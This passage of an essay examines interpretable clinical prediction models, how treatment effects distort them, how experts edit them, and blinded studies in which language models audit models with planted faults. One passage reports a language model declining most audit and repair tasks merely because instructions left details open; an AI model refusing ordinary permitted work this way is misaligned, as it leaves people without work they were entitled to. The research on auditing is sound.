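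Sperrin and colleagues first solve this by continuing to use the blood pressure measured before treatment. That becomes impractical with many treatments that affect several measurements, so their next model represents each treatment by its effects on risk factors such as blood pressure and weight. It assumes that two treatments that lower blood pressure equally also reduce risk equally through blood pressure. Fixing so many coefficients made the predictions less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.005, or half a percentage point.

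Their final version combines an ordinary prediction model, which estimates risk at the first visit, with a second part that uses causal values to adjust the estimate for later changes in treatment or risk factors. This reduced the calibration error to 0.001. The design would also help someone reading the model, because it separates terms that only need to predict well from terms meant to represent treatment effects.

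However, calibration compares predictions with outcomes under the treatment people received, so it cannot confirm what would have happened under a different treatment. For that, the method relies on a correct account of which factors affect which others, and Sperrin and colleagues say that whether their conditions are sufficient still needs to be verified.

The method is also easier to apply to blood pressure than to pneumonia, because many trials have tested blood-pressure drugs, while a trial that randomly sent asthmatic patients home would be unethical. The most important number in the asthma example, the 20% death rate without intensive care, would have to be estimated from the few untreated patients or from doctors' judgement.

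### Does a readable model at least prompt the right question?

Defenders of readable models can fairly reply that other models learn the same patterns without giving anyone a reason to ask about them. In the asthma case, an odd result led the researchers to ask their doctors to explain it.

The reply is right about asthma, because the graph contradicted what every doctor knows. But in the invented example, the asthma graph does this only when more than two thirds of asthmatics receive intensive care, and the heart failure graph never does. A model that predicts cost, a column in the wrong units, and the radiotherapy model can all produce exactly the graphs that a clinician expects.

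Before opening each graph, an auditor can ask whether doctors treat patients differently because of this input, and whether the hospital might withdraw that treatment because of the model's prediction. If both answers are yes, the graph is an unsafe guide to that decision, even if it looks sensible. The first answer will usually be yes, since Caruana calls treatment effects "ubiquitous" in medical data. The second depends on how the hospital uses the model. Patients lose little care if it is used to select who gets an extra phone call after discharge, but they can lose almost all the care a hospital provides if it is used to decide whom to send home.

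That leaves a long list of inputs to investigate in a triage model. Starting with the largest effects on the graphs can delay the discovery of serious risks, because the better a treatment works against a risk, the smaller that risk appears in the records. If two thirds of the asthmatics in the example had received intensive care, asthma would have had the smallest effect and come last on the list.

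## What happens when a suspect term is edited or removed?

Once an auditor judges a term unsafe for the intended use, the developer can repair the model in five main ways. Each relies on a different assumption and so suits different faults.

| Repair | What it assumes | Faults it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Set the term to zero | The input should not affect the decision, and no other term carries the same fault | A false effect whose true size nobody knows |
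| Redraw part of the curve | The editor knows roughly how high the curve should be | Thin tails, gaps with no patients, treatment effects measured elsewhere |
| Force the curve to rise or fall throughout | The true curve never turns | Small bumps in an input whose direction is certain |
| Delete the input and refit | Whatever other inputs take over from it is sound | Inputs recorded too late, or whose meaning has changed |
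| Correct the data and refit | Someone knows the right values | Filled-in averages, wrong units, missing inputs |

The heart rate curve in the pneumonia model is a good candidate for redrawing because it scores a normal pulse too high. Staff recorded normal pulses as zero, so the data contain no values in the normal range. A developer can lower the curve across that range to its score at zero without changing the prediction for anyone in the data. Refitting on the same records would not help, because those values would still be missing.

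The remedy for a late input, such as a visit from the palliative care team, is to delete it and refit the model. While that input is included, the model attributes to it some of the risk that is due to age and cancer, so the curves for age and cancer are too flat. Refitting attributes that risk to age and cancer, whereas setting the late input to zero would leave their curves too flat.

### Zeroing a term or refitting without it

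The same transfer of credit does harm in the case of asthma. In an invented group of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 have asthma. As before, intensive care has lowered the asthmatics' recorded risk to 5.75%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Wheezing has no effect of its own, but 80 of the 100 asthmatics wheeze, compared with 90 of the other 900 patients. The table shows each group's predicted risk.

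| Patients | Original model | Asthma set to zero | Refitted without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with asthma and wheezing | 5.75% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| 20 with asthma only | 5.75% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| 90 with wheezing only | 10% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| 810 with neither | 10% | 9.5% | 9.9% |

In the refitted model, wheezing lowers the log-odds by 0.23, because nearly half the patients who wheeze are asthmatics who received intensive care. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 9%, it sends home the 100 asthmatics when it uses the original model. When it uses the refitted model, it sends home 170 people, made up of 80 asthmatics and 90 patients it would have kept under the original model. It sends nobody home if the asthma term is set to zero.

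This is why Caruana advises developers to keep suspect inputs during fitting, let the model become as biased as it can, and edit it afterwards. The advice works best when the fault is concentrated in one term. An EBM often splits an effect between similar inputs, so the wheezing term may already include part of asthma's false protective effect, which zeroing the asthma graph would not remove. Heat maps that involve asthma would also remain. InterpretML has one command that deletes chosen terms and another that deletes an input along with every term that uses it.

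Caruana and colleagues list two further repairs. One is to refit without the asthmatic patients, which is different from refitting without the asthma column. In the example, the remaining 900 patients have a 10% risk whether or not they wheeze, so wheezing would not pick up any of asthma's effect. The model would then predict an asthmatic's risk as it would anyone else's, without any evidence that this is right. The other is to change every asthmatic's recorded outcome to death. They point out that this confuses care with death, and it would push asthmatics' predicted risk towards 100%.

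### Does removing a centred term leave the predictions unbiased?

Centring preserves the average log-odds but not the average risk. Caruana and colleagues are therefore not exactly right that a developer can remove any centred term without introducing bias, or that a model with every term removed would predict the observed death rate for everyone.

Removing a small term like asthma causes only a slight overall error. In the example, the recorded death rate is 9.58% and the average prediction after zeroing the term is 9.47%, a difference of about one death per 1,000 patients. Removing every term can cause a large error. Suppose 80% of patients have a risk of 4% and the other 20% have a risk of 38%. Their average risk is 10.8%, but a model with all its terms removed would predict 6.7% for everyone, because that is the risk corresponding to their average log-odds. Hsiao and colleagues correctly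 describe the baseline as the model's average output in log-odds after centring.

Calibration within groups changes even when the overall average barely moves. After zeroing, the model predicts 9.5% for the asthmatics, well above their recorded 5.75%, which is the purpose of the edit. Zeroing also has an unintended effect: it lowers the prediction for everyone without asthma from 10% to 9.5%. To avoid this, the editor can give asthmatics the same score as other patients, so that everyone gets 10%.

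InterpretML's command for scaling a term doesn't change the baseline, so users must adjust it themselves if they want to. Adjusting it to match recorded deaths can be dangerous after a correction for treatment. Suppose an editor raises the asthmatics' predicted risk to 20%, their true risk without intensive care. The average prediction would then be 11%, and lowering the baseline until the average matches the recorded 9.58% would reduce the other patients' predicted risk from 10% to 8.7%. If the hospital sends home patients whose predicted risk is below 9%, it would send home all of these other patients. The editor should check the baseline against patients whom the edit was not meant to affect.

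### Forcing a curve to rise or fall

Many relationships in medicine have a known direction, at least over part of their range. The usual way to impose that direction on a fitted curve is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never reverses direction. If the curve falls where it should rise, the method merges neighbouring bins and gives them their average score, weighted by the number of patients. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* does this to an age curve with one line of code.

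Suppose 200 patients aged 95 to 100 have a score of 0.35, and 10 patients over 100 have a score of 0.10. Isotonic regression gives both groups a score of 0.34. This raises the scores of the few oldest patients and hardly changes the others, as a doctor would want.

The method is less suitable for a fall caused by treatment. If 300 patients with moderately raised creatinine have a score of 0.60, and 300 with very high creatinine have 0.20 because they received dialysis, the method gives both groups 0.40. This reduces the error in the second group but introduces one in the first. Raising the second group to 0.60 would be safer. According to InterpretML, its command also changes only the single curve, so a heat map can still make the prediction fall as the input rises.

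A developer can instead impose the direction during fitting, but correlated inputs may then undo it. In *Monotone models*, a discussion that the user Garve opened on InterpretML's project page, Caruana gives the example of a dataset with two copies of one input. If the developer constrains only one copy, the forbidden shape reappears in the other copy's curve. For instance, if risk falls by 0.4 at high creatinine, the constrained copy's curve can stay flat while the other copy's curve falls by 0.4. The constrained curve then meets the requirement, but the model's predictions are unchanged.

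Editing after fitting avoids this reaction, but the fault is still split between the copies. Without a constraint, each copy's curve would fall by about 0.2, so correcting only one would remove half the fault. Garve objected that an edit after fitting only alters what the model has already learned, and other users wanted constraints during fitting because they work in regulated industries. Caruana agreed that constraints during fitting are best when every input needs one. InterpretML now offers both methods but almost always recommends editing afterwards. The exceptions are investigation and cases where the true relationship is certain to only rise or only fall, as in some physical systems.

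The best measurements of how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance come from lending. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted-tree models with and without the constraints on five datasets of borrowers and companies. The relative loss of AUC ranged from almost nothing to about 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. The models were ordinary boosted trees, not EBMs, and a hospital's data on a few thousand patients may be more like the smaller datasets.

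Individual predictions can also change in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) reports that constraints pushed borrowers' predicted risks towards the mean. If the same happened in a hospital's model, the sickest patients would get lower predicted risks than before.

### Physicians and data scientists with an editing tool

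*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser-based tool for editing these graphs. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring bin, make it rise or fall throughout, or set it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected range, or for a chosen subgroup such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest.

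Two physicians on the research team used it on two models. The first model came from 26,564 children at a large hospital and predicted who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician made these changes, among others:

- The risk peaked at a temperature of 96°F, with no physiological reason, so the physician drew a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.
- The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether drugs brought the fever down. The physician levelled the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.
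- For fast breathing, the physician made the curve rise throughout but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a plateau. Children on that plateau often have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need sepsis treatment.
- The risk fell at very low blood pressures, many of them probably recording errors. The physician raised it, preferring a false alarm to a missed case.

The physician called it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviour from a model. The edits assume the output measures how likely a child is to have sepsis, although the model learned to predict which children doctors treated for it. Wang and colleagues even describe the vertical axis as the risk of dying. They do not report how the edits changed accuracy, but they planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital and monitor it there.

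In the second model, the pneumonia model, the team raised the risk of patients over 100 to that of slightly younger patients, smoothed the jump in risk at age 86, and set the asthma term to zero. They report that the edit for patients over 100 reduced accuracy by 0.0004 on 5,000 patients from the training data, a loss of two correct predictions. The edit affected only 28 people, two of whom survived but were now wrongly predicted to die. Overall accuracy barely changes when an edit affects so few people, whether the edit is good or bad.

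Seven data scientists then tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. All gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the InterpretML project page and already used such models at work. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little, and five participants thought this made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the curve for these applicants anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another would not change it without consulting a finance expert.

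### An edit that made the test results worse

The most detailed recent case of editing an EBM with expert knowledge comes from earthquake engineering. Hsiao and colleagues wanted to stop their model treating shallow groundwater and violent shaking as protective. They took the parts of the model's curves for these two variables that they trusted, and fitted smooth curves to them that could only fall or only rise. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a single step by hand.

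They then built a new version of each related heat map by adding the two edited curves and rescaling the sum to the old map's range. Where the old and new maps differed by more than 40% of that range, they used the new value. In the map of groundwater and shaking, this replaced about 12% of the cells.

| Result on test sites | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
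| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site near a river, where the ground had not moved, the contribution from the heat map for river distance and shaking changed from −3.7 to +3.2, which multiplies the predicted odds of ground movement by about 1,000. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's reasoning is still more trustworthy, because the original was right for the wrong physical reason.

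Their method may explain some of the loss. The model already contains both curves, so replacing any part of the old heat map with their sum counts the same trends twice there. A sum of two curves contains no interaction, so purification would move it out of the heat map entirely.

The asthma pattern fails as soon as a hospital acts on it. But if soil type protected the sites in Christchurch, the soil will still be there in the next earthquake, and the original model may predict better there than the edited one. The edit could help in a city with different soil, but Hsiao and colleagues did not test that. Adding soil type to the data and refitting the model would address the suspected cause directly.

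### Why test accuracy cannot validate a correction for treatment

A fall in test accuracy is a valid warning about the earthquake edits, but it would not be for edits to the asthma term. The next table shows the results of applying three versions of that term to the 1,000 invented patients. The AUC measures how well asthma alone ranks patients in the hospital's records.

| Effect of asthma in the model | Predicted risk for asthmatics | AUC on the records |
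|---|---|---|
| −0.60, as fitted | 5.75% | 0.522 |
| 0, after zeroing | 9.5% | 0.500 |
| +0.81, the true effect without intensive care | 20% | 0.478 |

The version of the model that is most dangerous for deciding whom to send home scores best, and the correct version scores worse than guessing, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Calibration checks are misleading for the same reason, since the correct version predicts far more deaths among asthmatics than were recorded. Testing at another hospital would not help if that hospital also sends most asthmatics to intensive care.

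Test accuracy is still useful for other repairs. If an editor removes a bump as noise, predictions for new patients should not get worse. If the fault was a wrong unit or missing values filled in with an average, the developer can also correct the test data and compare the models on the corrected version.

To validate a correction for treatment, an editor needs evidence about patients who did not receive it. A randomised trial is the best source, where one is ethical. Otherwise the editor can look for patients who went untreated for reasons that had little to do with how ill they were, such as a full intensive care unit or a hospital with a different policy. Such evidence is often limited. With 10 deaths among 50 untreated asthmatics, the true risk could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the right score for asthma could be from about +0.1 to +1.5, even before allowing for how doctors chose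 those 50.

An editor can at least check whether this uncertainty affects any decision. Setting a term to zero is also a guess, and it may understate the risk for some patients. For an asthmatic whose other terms and baseline add up to −3.00, setting the asthma term to zero gives a risk of 4.7%, and a hospital with a cut-off of 9% would send this patient home. Setting it to +0.81 gives a risk of 10.1%, and the hospital would keep the patient. If plausible scores lead to different decisions, a doctor should decide the case without relying on the model.

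### Errors that editors introduce

An edit replaces a pattern in the data with somebody's belief, which may be wrong. If people over 100 really are unusually robust, raising their predicted risk was a mistake. An editor who removes every surprising pattern will remove any real discoveries along with the faults. The twelve doctors in Münster hardly agreed on which graphs to keep, so one physician's edits may reflect personal opinion more than medical knowledge.

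Some edits also reflect a preference for one kind of error over another. Wang and colleagues explain that they raised uncertain sepsis scores because a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and that they might do the opposite for prostate cancer screening. This aim is reasonable, but once an editor raises a curve for safety, the output is no longer a best estimate of risk. A hospital can usually achieve the same aim more openly by lowering the cut-off for action or by flagging suspicious measurements for a doctor to check.

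People can also edit a model to do deliberate harm. One of the seven data scientists worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent people from introducing bias or manipulating predictions. They called for research on how to audit and regulate edits in *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, and again a year later.

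### What an edit should leave on record

GAM Changer saves each edit as a snapshot of the model with a time, an identifier and an automatic description. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must confirm every edit before saving the final model. The description covers what changed, but users have to add the reason. For the invented asthma example, scaled up to 10,000 patients, a full record might look like this.

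| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Asthma compared with no asthma, from −0.60 to +0.81 |
| Reason | Intensive care lowered the recorded deaths, and the hospital may withhold it because of this model |
| Evidence | 10 deaths among 50 untreated asthmatics; plausible scores from +0.1 to +1.5 |
| Patients affected | 1,000 of 10,000; none now falls below the 9% cut-off |
| Effect on the records | 200 deaths predicted among asthmatics, 58 recorded |
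| Related terms checked | Wheezing, number of diseases, heat maps with asthma, baseline |
| Permitted use | Decisions about admission, not forecasts of deaths |
| People | Who proposed the edit, who approved it and who disagreed |
| Next review | At every refit, or when intensive care policy changes |

The developer should keep the original model with this record, because later evidence may show that the edit was wrong. The reason for the edit matters most after the hospital starts using the model. If the edit works, asthmatics will continue to receive intensive care and about 5.75% of them will die, although the model predicts 20%. A new developer who sees this gap and has no explanation for it may "correct" it by restoring the old score. Refitting the model on newer records would also undo the edit automatically, because the model would again learn the false pattern that asthma protects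 patients.

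## Do audits find known faults, and do they need a glass box?

A developer can repair only the faults that an audit finds, and an ordinary audit doesn't show how many it missed. If reviewers find six faults in a pneumonia model, it may have contained six or sixty. To measure what an audit misses, someone has to plant faults without telling the auditor what they are, then count how many the auditor finds. The test also needs sound models, to expose an auditor who finds every planted fault only by objecting to everything.

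An auditor can use the share of planted faults found to estimate how many genuine faults were missed, but only if genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may not be. For example, if an auditor finds eight of ten planted faults and twelve genuine ones, the estimate is that the model had about 15 genuine faults (12 divided by 0.8), so about three remain. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained four small neural networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention, and planted the same fault in each. A language model found the planted fault in all four. The networks also passed 24% to 28% of the requests whose only problem was a dose goal for a structure missing from the patient's file. This fault had arisen by accident, and the language model did not report it for any of the four.

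### A blinded test on stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in models trained on real patient data in their November preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries. They trained on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing. From 25 inputs, they predicted death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they fitted a logistic regression, an EBM, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, which gave eight clean models.

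They then made three faulty copies of each by changing its log-odds in one of these ways:

- Subtract 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost part of their visual field. This lowers a risk of 20% to about 8%.
- Reverse the effect of an established risk factor, so that older patients, for example, look safer.
- Add or subtract 1 above an arbitrary value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 179.

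The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could only write code that sent invented patients to the model and returned their log-odds. It could not see graphs, weights or patient records. With a pneumonia model, for example, such an auditor could submit the same patient with and without asthma and compare the results.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told which were faulty. An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. A program then assessed the reports using rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first audit.

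| Planted fault | Faulty models | Runs that found it | Models where a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with risk too low | 8 | 24 of 24 | 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 8 | 21 of 24 | 8 |
| Arbitrary step | 8 | 24 of 24 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 69 of 72 | 24 |

The language model found the fault in 96% of runs. The three runs on each audited model always agreed, so the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 23 successes in 24 models.

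The script in the last column is an ordinary program written by Liu and Yang. It also worked through predictions alone, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. It had a large advantage, because they knew which three kinds of fault to look for, gave it a list of ten established risk factors, and had it measure faults in the same way as the check. The language model had to supply its own medical knowledge and design its own search. But its prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so neither result shows how an auditor would do with a kind that nobody had thought of, which was what worried the pneumonia team in the 1990s.

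### Would the test have caught asthma?

GPT-6 Astra missed only one fault, which was in a logistic regression for death. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 in the clean model and lowered them by 0.29 in the faulty copy. This was the smallest of the planted reversals, and it is close in size to the effect in the pneumonia model, where asthma lowers the log-odds by about 0.22.

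The fault's size may not fully explain why it was missed. All three runs found a fault that reversed the effect of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in one of the neural networks. That fault changed the affected patients' log-odds by 0.63 on average, only slightly more than the 0.58 for the missed fault. Still, the study gives little evidence about faults as small as the asthma fault.

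The faults were also cleaner than natural ones, because Liu and Yang added them to finished models. A model that learns a fault from its data may learn only part of it. An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. It lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65 by 3.0 in log-odds, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. The network trained on these records gave the group log-odds only 1.6 lower than a network trained on correct records did.

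None of the planted faults in either study resembled the one in the heart failure example, where treatment makes a real danger look smaller but not protective.

### False alarms

In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. For example, a reported step had to change the model's average prediction by at least 0.25 to pass. Many reports described smaller steps, often stating their size correctly. Liu and Yang therefore sorted the failures again, using thresholds they chose after seeing the results.

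| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but too small | True of some patients only | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

On this count, only 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. But most of those reports were of steps, and the others were much less reliable. More than half of the "wrong direction" reports, the kind that would cover asthma, described something that was not in the model. Of the 22 that passed the check, at least 21 were planted reversals, since 21 runs found one. At most one of the other 92 reports passed. The clean models may have had no reversed risk factors to find, so few other reports could have passed, but a reviewer who receives a "wrong direction" report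 should check it against the model before looking for a medical explanation.

The number of reports depended heavily on the kind of model, with 22.5 per run for EBMs, 19.0 for boosted trees, 4.1 for neural networks and 1.5 for logistic regressions. The curves of EBMs and the predictions of boosted trees consist of steps, so there are many small jumps to report, and the higher count doesn't mean that EBMs have more faults.

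The order of the list helps when the model has a serious fault. The planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model.

If a hospital audited 100 models and 10 had a fault like the planted ones, the audit would list that fault first for about 9 of the 10. It would also produce lists for about 79 of the 90 sound models. After a program checked the first item on each list, about 22 items from sound models would remain, along with the 9 serious faults. Some of the 22 would be real irregularities. These rates are rough because they come from only eight clean models, but the drop from 79 to 22 shows why the automatic check is worth running, especially as it needs only more queries.

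### Do the surprises hold in new patients?

Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that were not standard medical knowledge. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships from the clean models that were not on the researchers' list of established factors. The researchers tested each one in the later patients, adjusting for all 25 inputs. They counted a relationship as holding if its effect had the stated direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

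| Source of the relationships | Held, as first listed | Held, among those that passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Statistical scan of the training data | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs of inputs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first figure makes the scan look better than it was, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two sources did about equally well, and the scan had found nearly all the same relationships.

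A relationship that failed the test may still be real, because about 7,600 patients are too few to confirm many weak interactions. But only 103 of the 601 surprising relationships passed the same test on the patients the models had learned from, so most were too weak to tell from noise even in that data. A clinician who finds an unexpected bump in an EBM graph may likewise not be able to tell whether it is noise, however accurately the graph shows the model.

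Refitting a model to resampled patients doesn't always expose a false pattern. In their simulation, Liu and Yang trained three networks on resamples of the same patients. All three contained a negative interaction between the same two laboratory values (−0.55, −0.57 and −0.85), although the formula that generated the outcomes had none.

### Does an auditor need the weights?

The simulated study was designed to separate the effect of seeing a network's weights, the numbers inside it, from the effect of being able to calculate. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of 353 to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. It did equally well with the weights or with only the predictions. It also found the women farmers in all six runs, three with the weights and three without.

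Without code, it could read the raw weights of the 353-weight networks but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. It also declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when given no code and a single sentence of general instruction, usually because the request left something open, such as which patients to compare a subgroup with. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose a sensible option and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. A hospital that gets no useful answer should therefore try better instructions before concluding that the method has failed.

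*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) examined language models' failed attempts to work out hidden rules from examples, and sorted them into explanations that were too complicated and ones that overlooked something. Letting the model choose its own queries helped more with oversights when the task was hard. Older models had more trouble with queries.

Nusrat and Nusrat tested the opposite arrangement. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the weights of small networks and a written protocol, with no tools. In the main test, Nusrat and Nusrat planted three kinds of fault:

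- The network ignored one of the protocol's four rules. The language model identified all 12 of these.
- A dose threshold was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. It identified all three.
- The network approved faulty requests when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. It identified one of three.

It did worse at recognising sound networks. It cleared only two of the five without Nusrat and Nusrat having to cut its reasoning short and demand an answer. A program separated every faulty network from every sound one in 0.4 seconds by running them all on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the protocol. An auditor of a pneumonia model can't make that comparison, because no protocol states each patient's correct risk of death.

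Queries can also miss a fault confined to a narrow range of target volumes, because they reveal it only if some of the invented requests fall inside that range. With up to 150 requests of its own choosing, the language model again found the fault in only one of the three networks.

### Language models that read the graphs

An EBM's graphs are much easier to read than a network's weights, and in two earlier papers, researchers gave such graphs directly to a language model. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues wrote each curve of a pneumonia model as a list of ranges and scores. They gave GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, one list at a time, then asked it to rank the most surprising patterns in the whole pneumonia model.

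Some of its findings were useful. It flagged impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and a fall in risk at high creatinine, which human readers of these data have also questioned. Others were doubtful. It flagged the fall in risk as systolic blood pressure rises as surprising, but in pneumonia low blood pressure is the danger sign. It also suggested that patients with a sodium level between 0 and 110 did well because doctors treated them aggressively. Nobody can live with a sodium level near zero, so that range probably includes zeros for tests that nobody ordered. The published list of findings does not mention asthma.

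GPT-4 also gave a wrong answer that Lengerich and colleagues call correct. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it found the right score on the age curve, +0.29, but converted it to a probability of 57.2% without including the baseline. About 11% of patients in the data died, and adding 0.29 to the log-odds of an 11% risk gives about 14%.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured the basic reading skills on 31 graphs from several datasets.

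| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a graph | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling. Bordt and colleagues excuse most of these errors because the reversals were small. But an auditor may be looking for a small reversal, such as the fall in pneumonia risk after age 100.

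Bordt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was describing the graph or repeating what it had learned in training. When they swapped the scores for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, its description changed to match, and it called the result counterintuitive. Its descriptions also matched the graphs when they turned a model of iris flowers upside down. They say that these few examples are far from conclusive. GPT-3.5 did answer without seeing a graph when Lengerich and colleagues asked it about a pneumonia model they had never shown it, and it listed five surprises. Given the same question, GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs.

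Newer language models would probably make fewer reading errors, but neither paper measured how many faults GPT-4 missed or how many of the surprises it reported were false. For clinical validation, Bordt and colleagues report only one clinician's view that the creatinine answer was accurate and potentially useful. They say experts must verify such answers.

The stroke study doesn't fill this gap, because GPT-6 Astra audited the EBMs through their predictions and never saw their graphs. The graphs would not have shown the planted faults anyway, since Liu and Yang added the faults to the EBM's output. To compare reading and querying fairly, someone would have to plant faults in the training data, fit an EBM, and give its graphs to one group of auditors and its predictions to another.

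### The argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build models people can read from the start, because explaining unreadable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

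One reason for this view is that an explanation can misrepresent the model. A hospital could replace the model with a simple summary if the two agreed for every patient. Where they disagree, the summary is wrong about what the model predicts, and a reader of the summary can't tell which patients are affected.

The stroke study shows how large this problem is for a good summary. For each model, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula meant to reproduce its log-odds. The formulas had an average R² of 0.976 (1 is a perfect match), better than the 0.959 for formulas that an analyst had fitted by a standard method, but the typical errors were less reassuring.

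| Model described | R² | Average error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| EBM | 0.990 | 0.085 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 |

For neural networks, the average error is larger than the asthma effect in the pneumonia model. A formula could still describe one input correctly, but someone would have to query the network to check. The formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms. Each EBM had at most 35 graphs, which together reproduce the model exactly.

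Other critics doubt that explanations help clinicians. Liu and Yang cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) as a warning that explanations added to a black box can mislead. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes such explanations as unstable, limited in fidelity and insufficiently validated in clinics. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that an explanation may make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. It also presents the view that accuracy and validation matter more than explaining how the system works.

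A readable model avoids the criticism about fidelity but not the others. An exact display can still mislead, as with the apartment-price formula and the asthma graph, so it is justified only if it helps someone make a better decision.

### What does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Rudin's advice is easier to follow if readable models predict about as well as black boxes. They did on the pneumonia data. In the stroke study, the EBMs had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, compared with 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.789 to 0.791 for neural networks.

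Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*. They predicted death within a year for 12 million adults in Ontario, of whom 1% died. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, did best. The Münster team used precision-recall AUC (PR-AUC), a measure for rare outcomes.

| Model | AUC | PR-AUC | Calibration error |
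|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.0022 |
| EBM, 50 rounds, 15 pairs | 0.926 | 0.249 | 0.0021 |
| EBM, 1,000 rounds, 20 pairs | 0.931 | 0.268 | 0.0008 |
| CatBoost | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.0003 |

The better EBM scored 0.002 lower in AUC and 0.013 lower in PR-AUC. With 3.6 million test patients, the difference is probably not due to chance. But Habbous and colleagues did not tune the models systematically, and fitting the EBM for longer had already helped a great deal, so part of the gap may come from unfinished fitting. Better data mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Giving CatBoost more detailed information on cancer and kidney disease raised its PR-AUC from 0.281 to 0.290.

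A loss of this size could matter to a health service that can offer help to only a few thousand people. For most hospital decisions based on a table of a few dozen inputs, it seems small enough to accept in exchange for a model that people can read. The comparison doesn't extend to scans or free text, where a GAM can't take the raw data as input.

### What reading adds to querying

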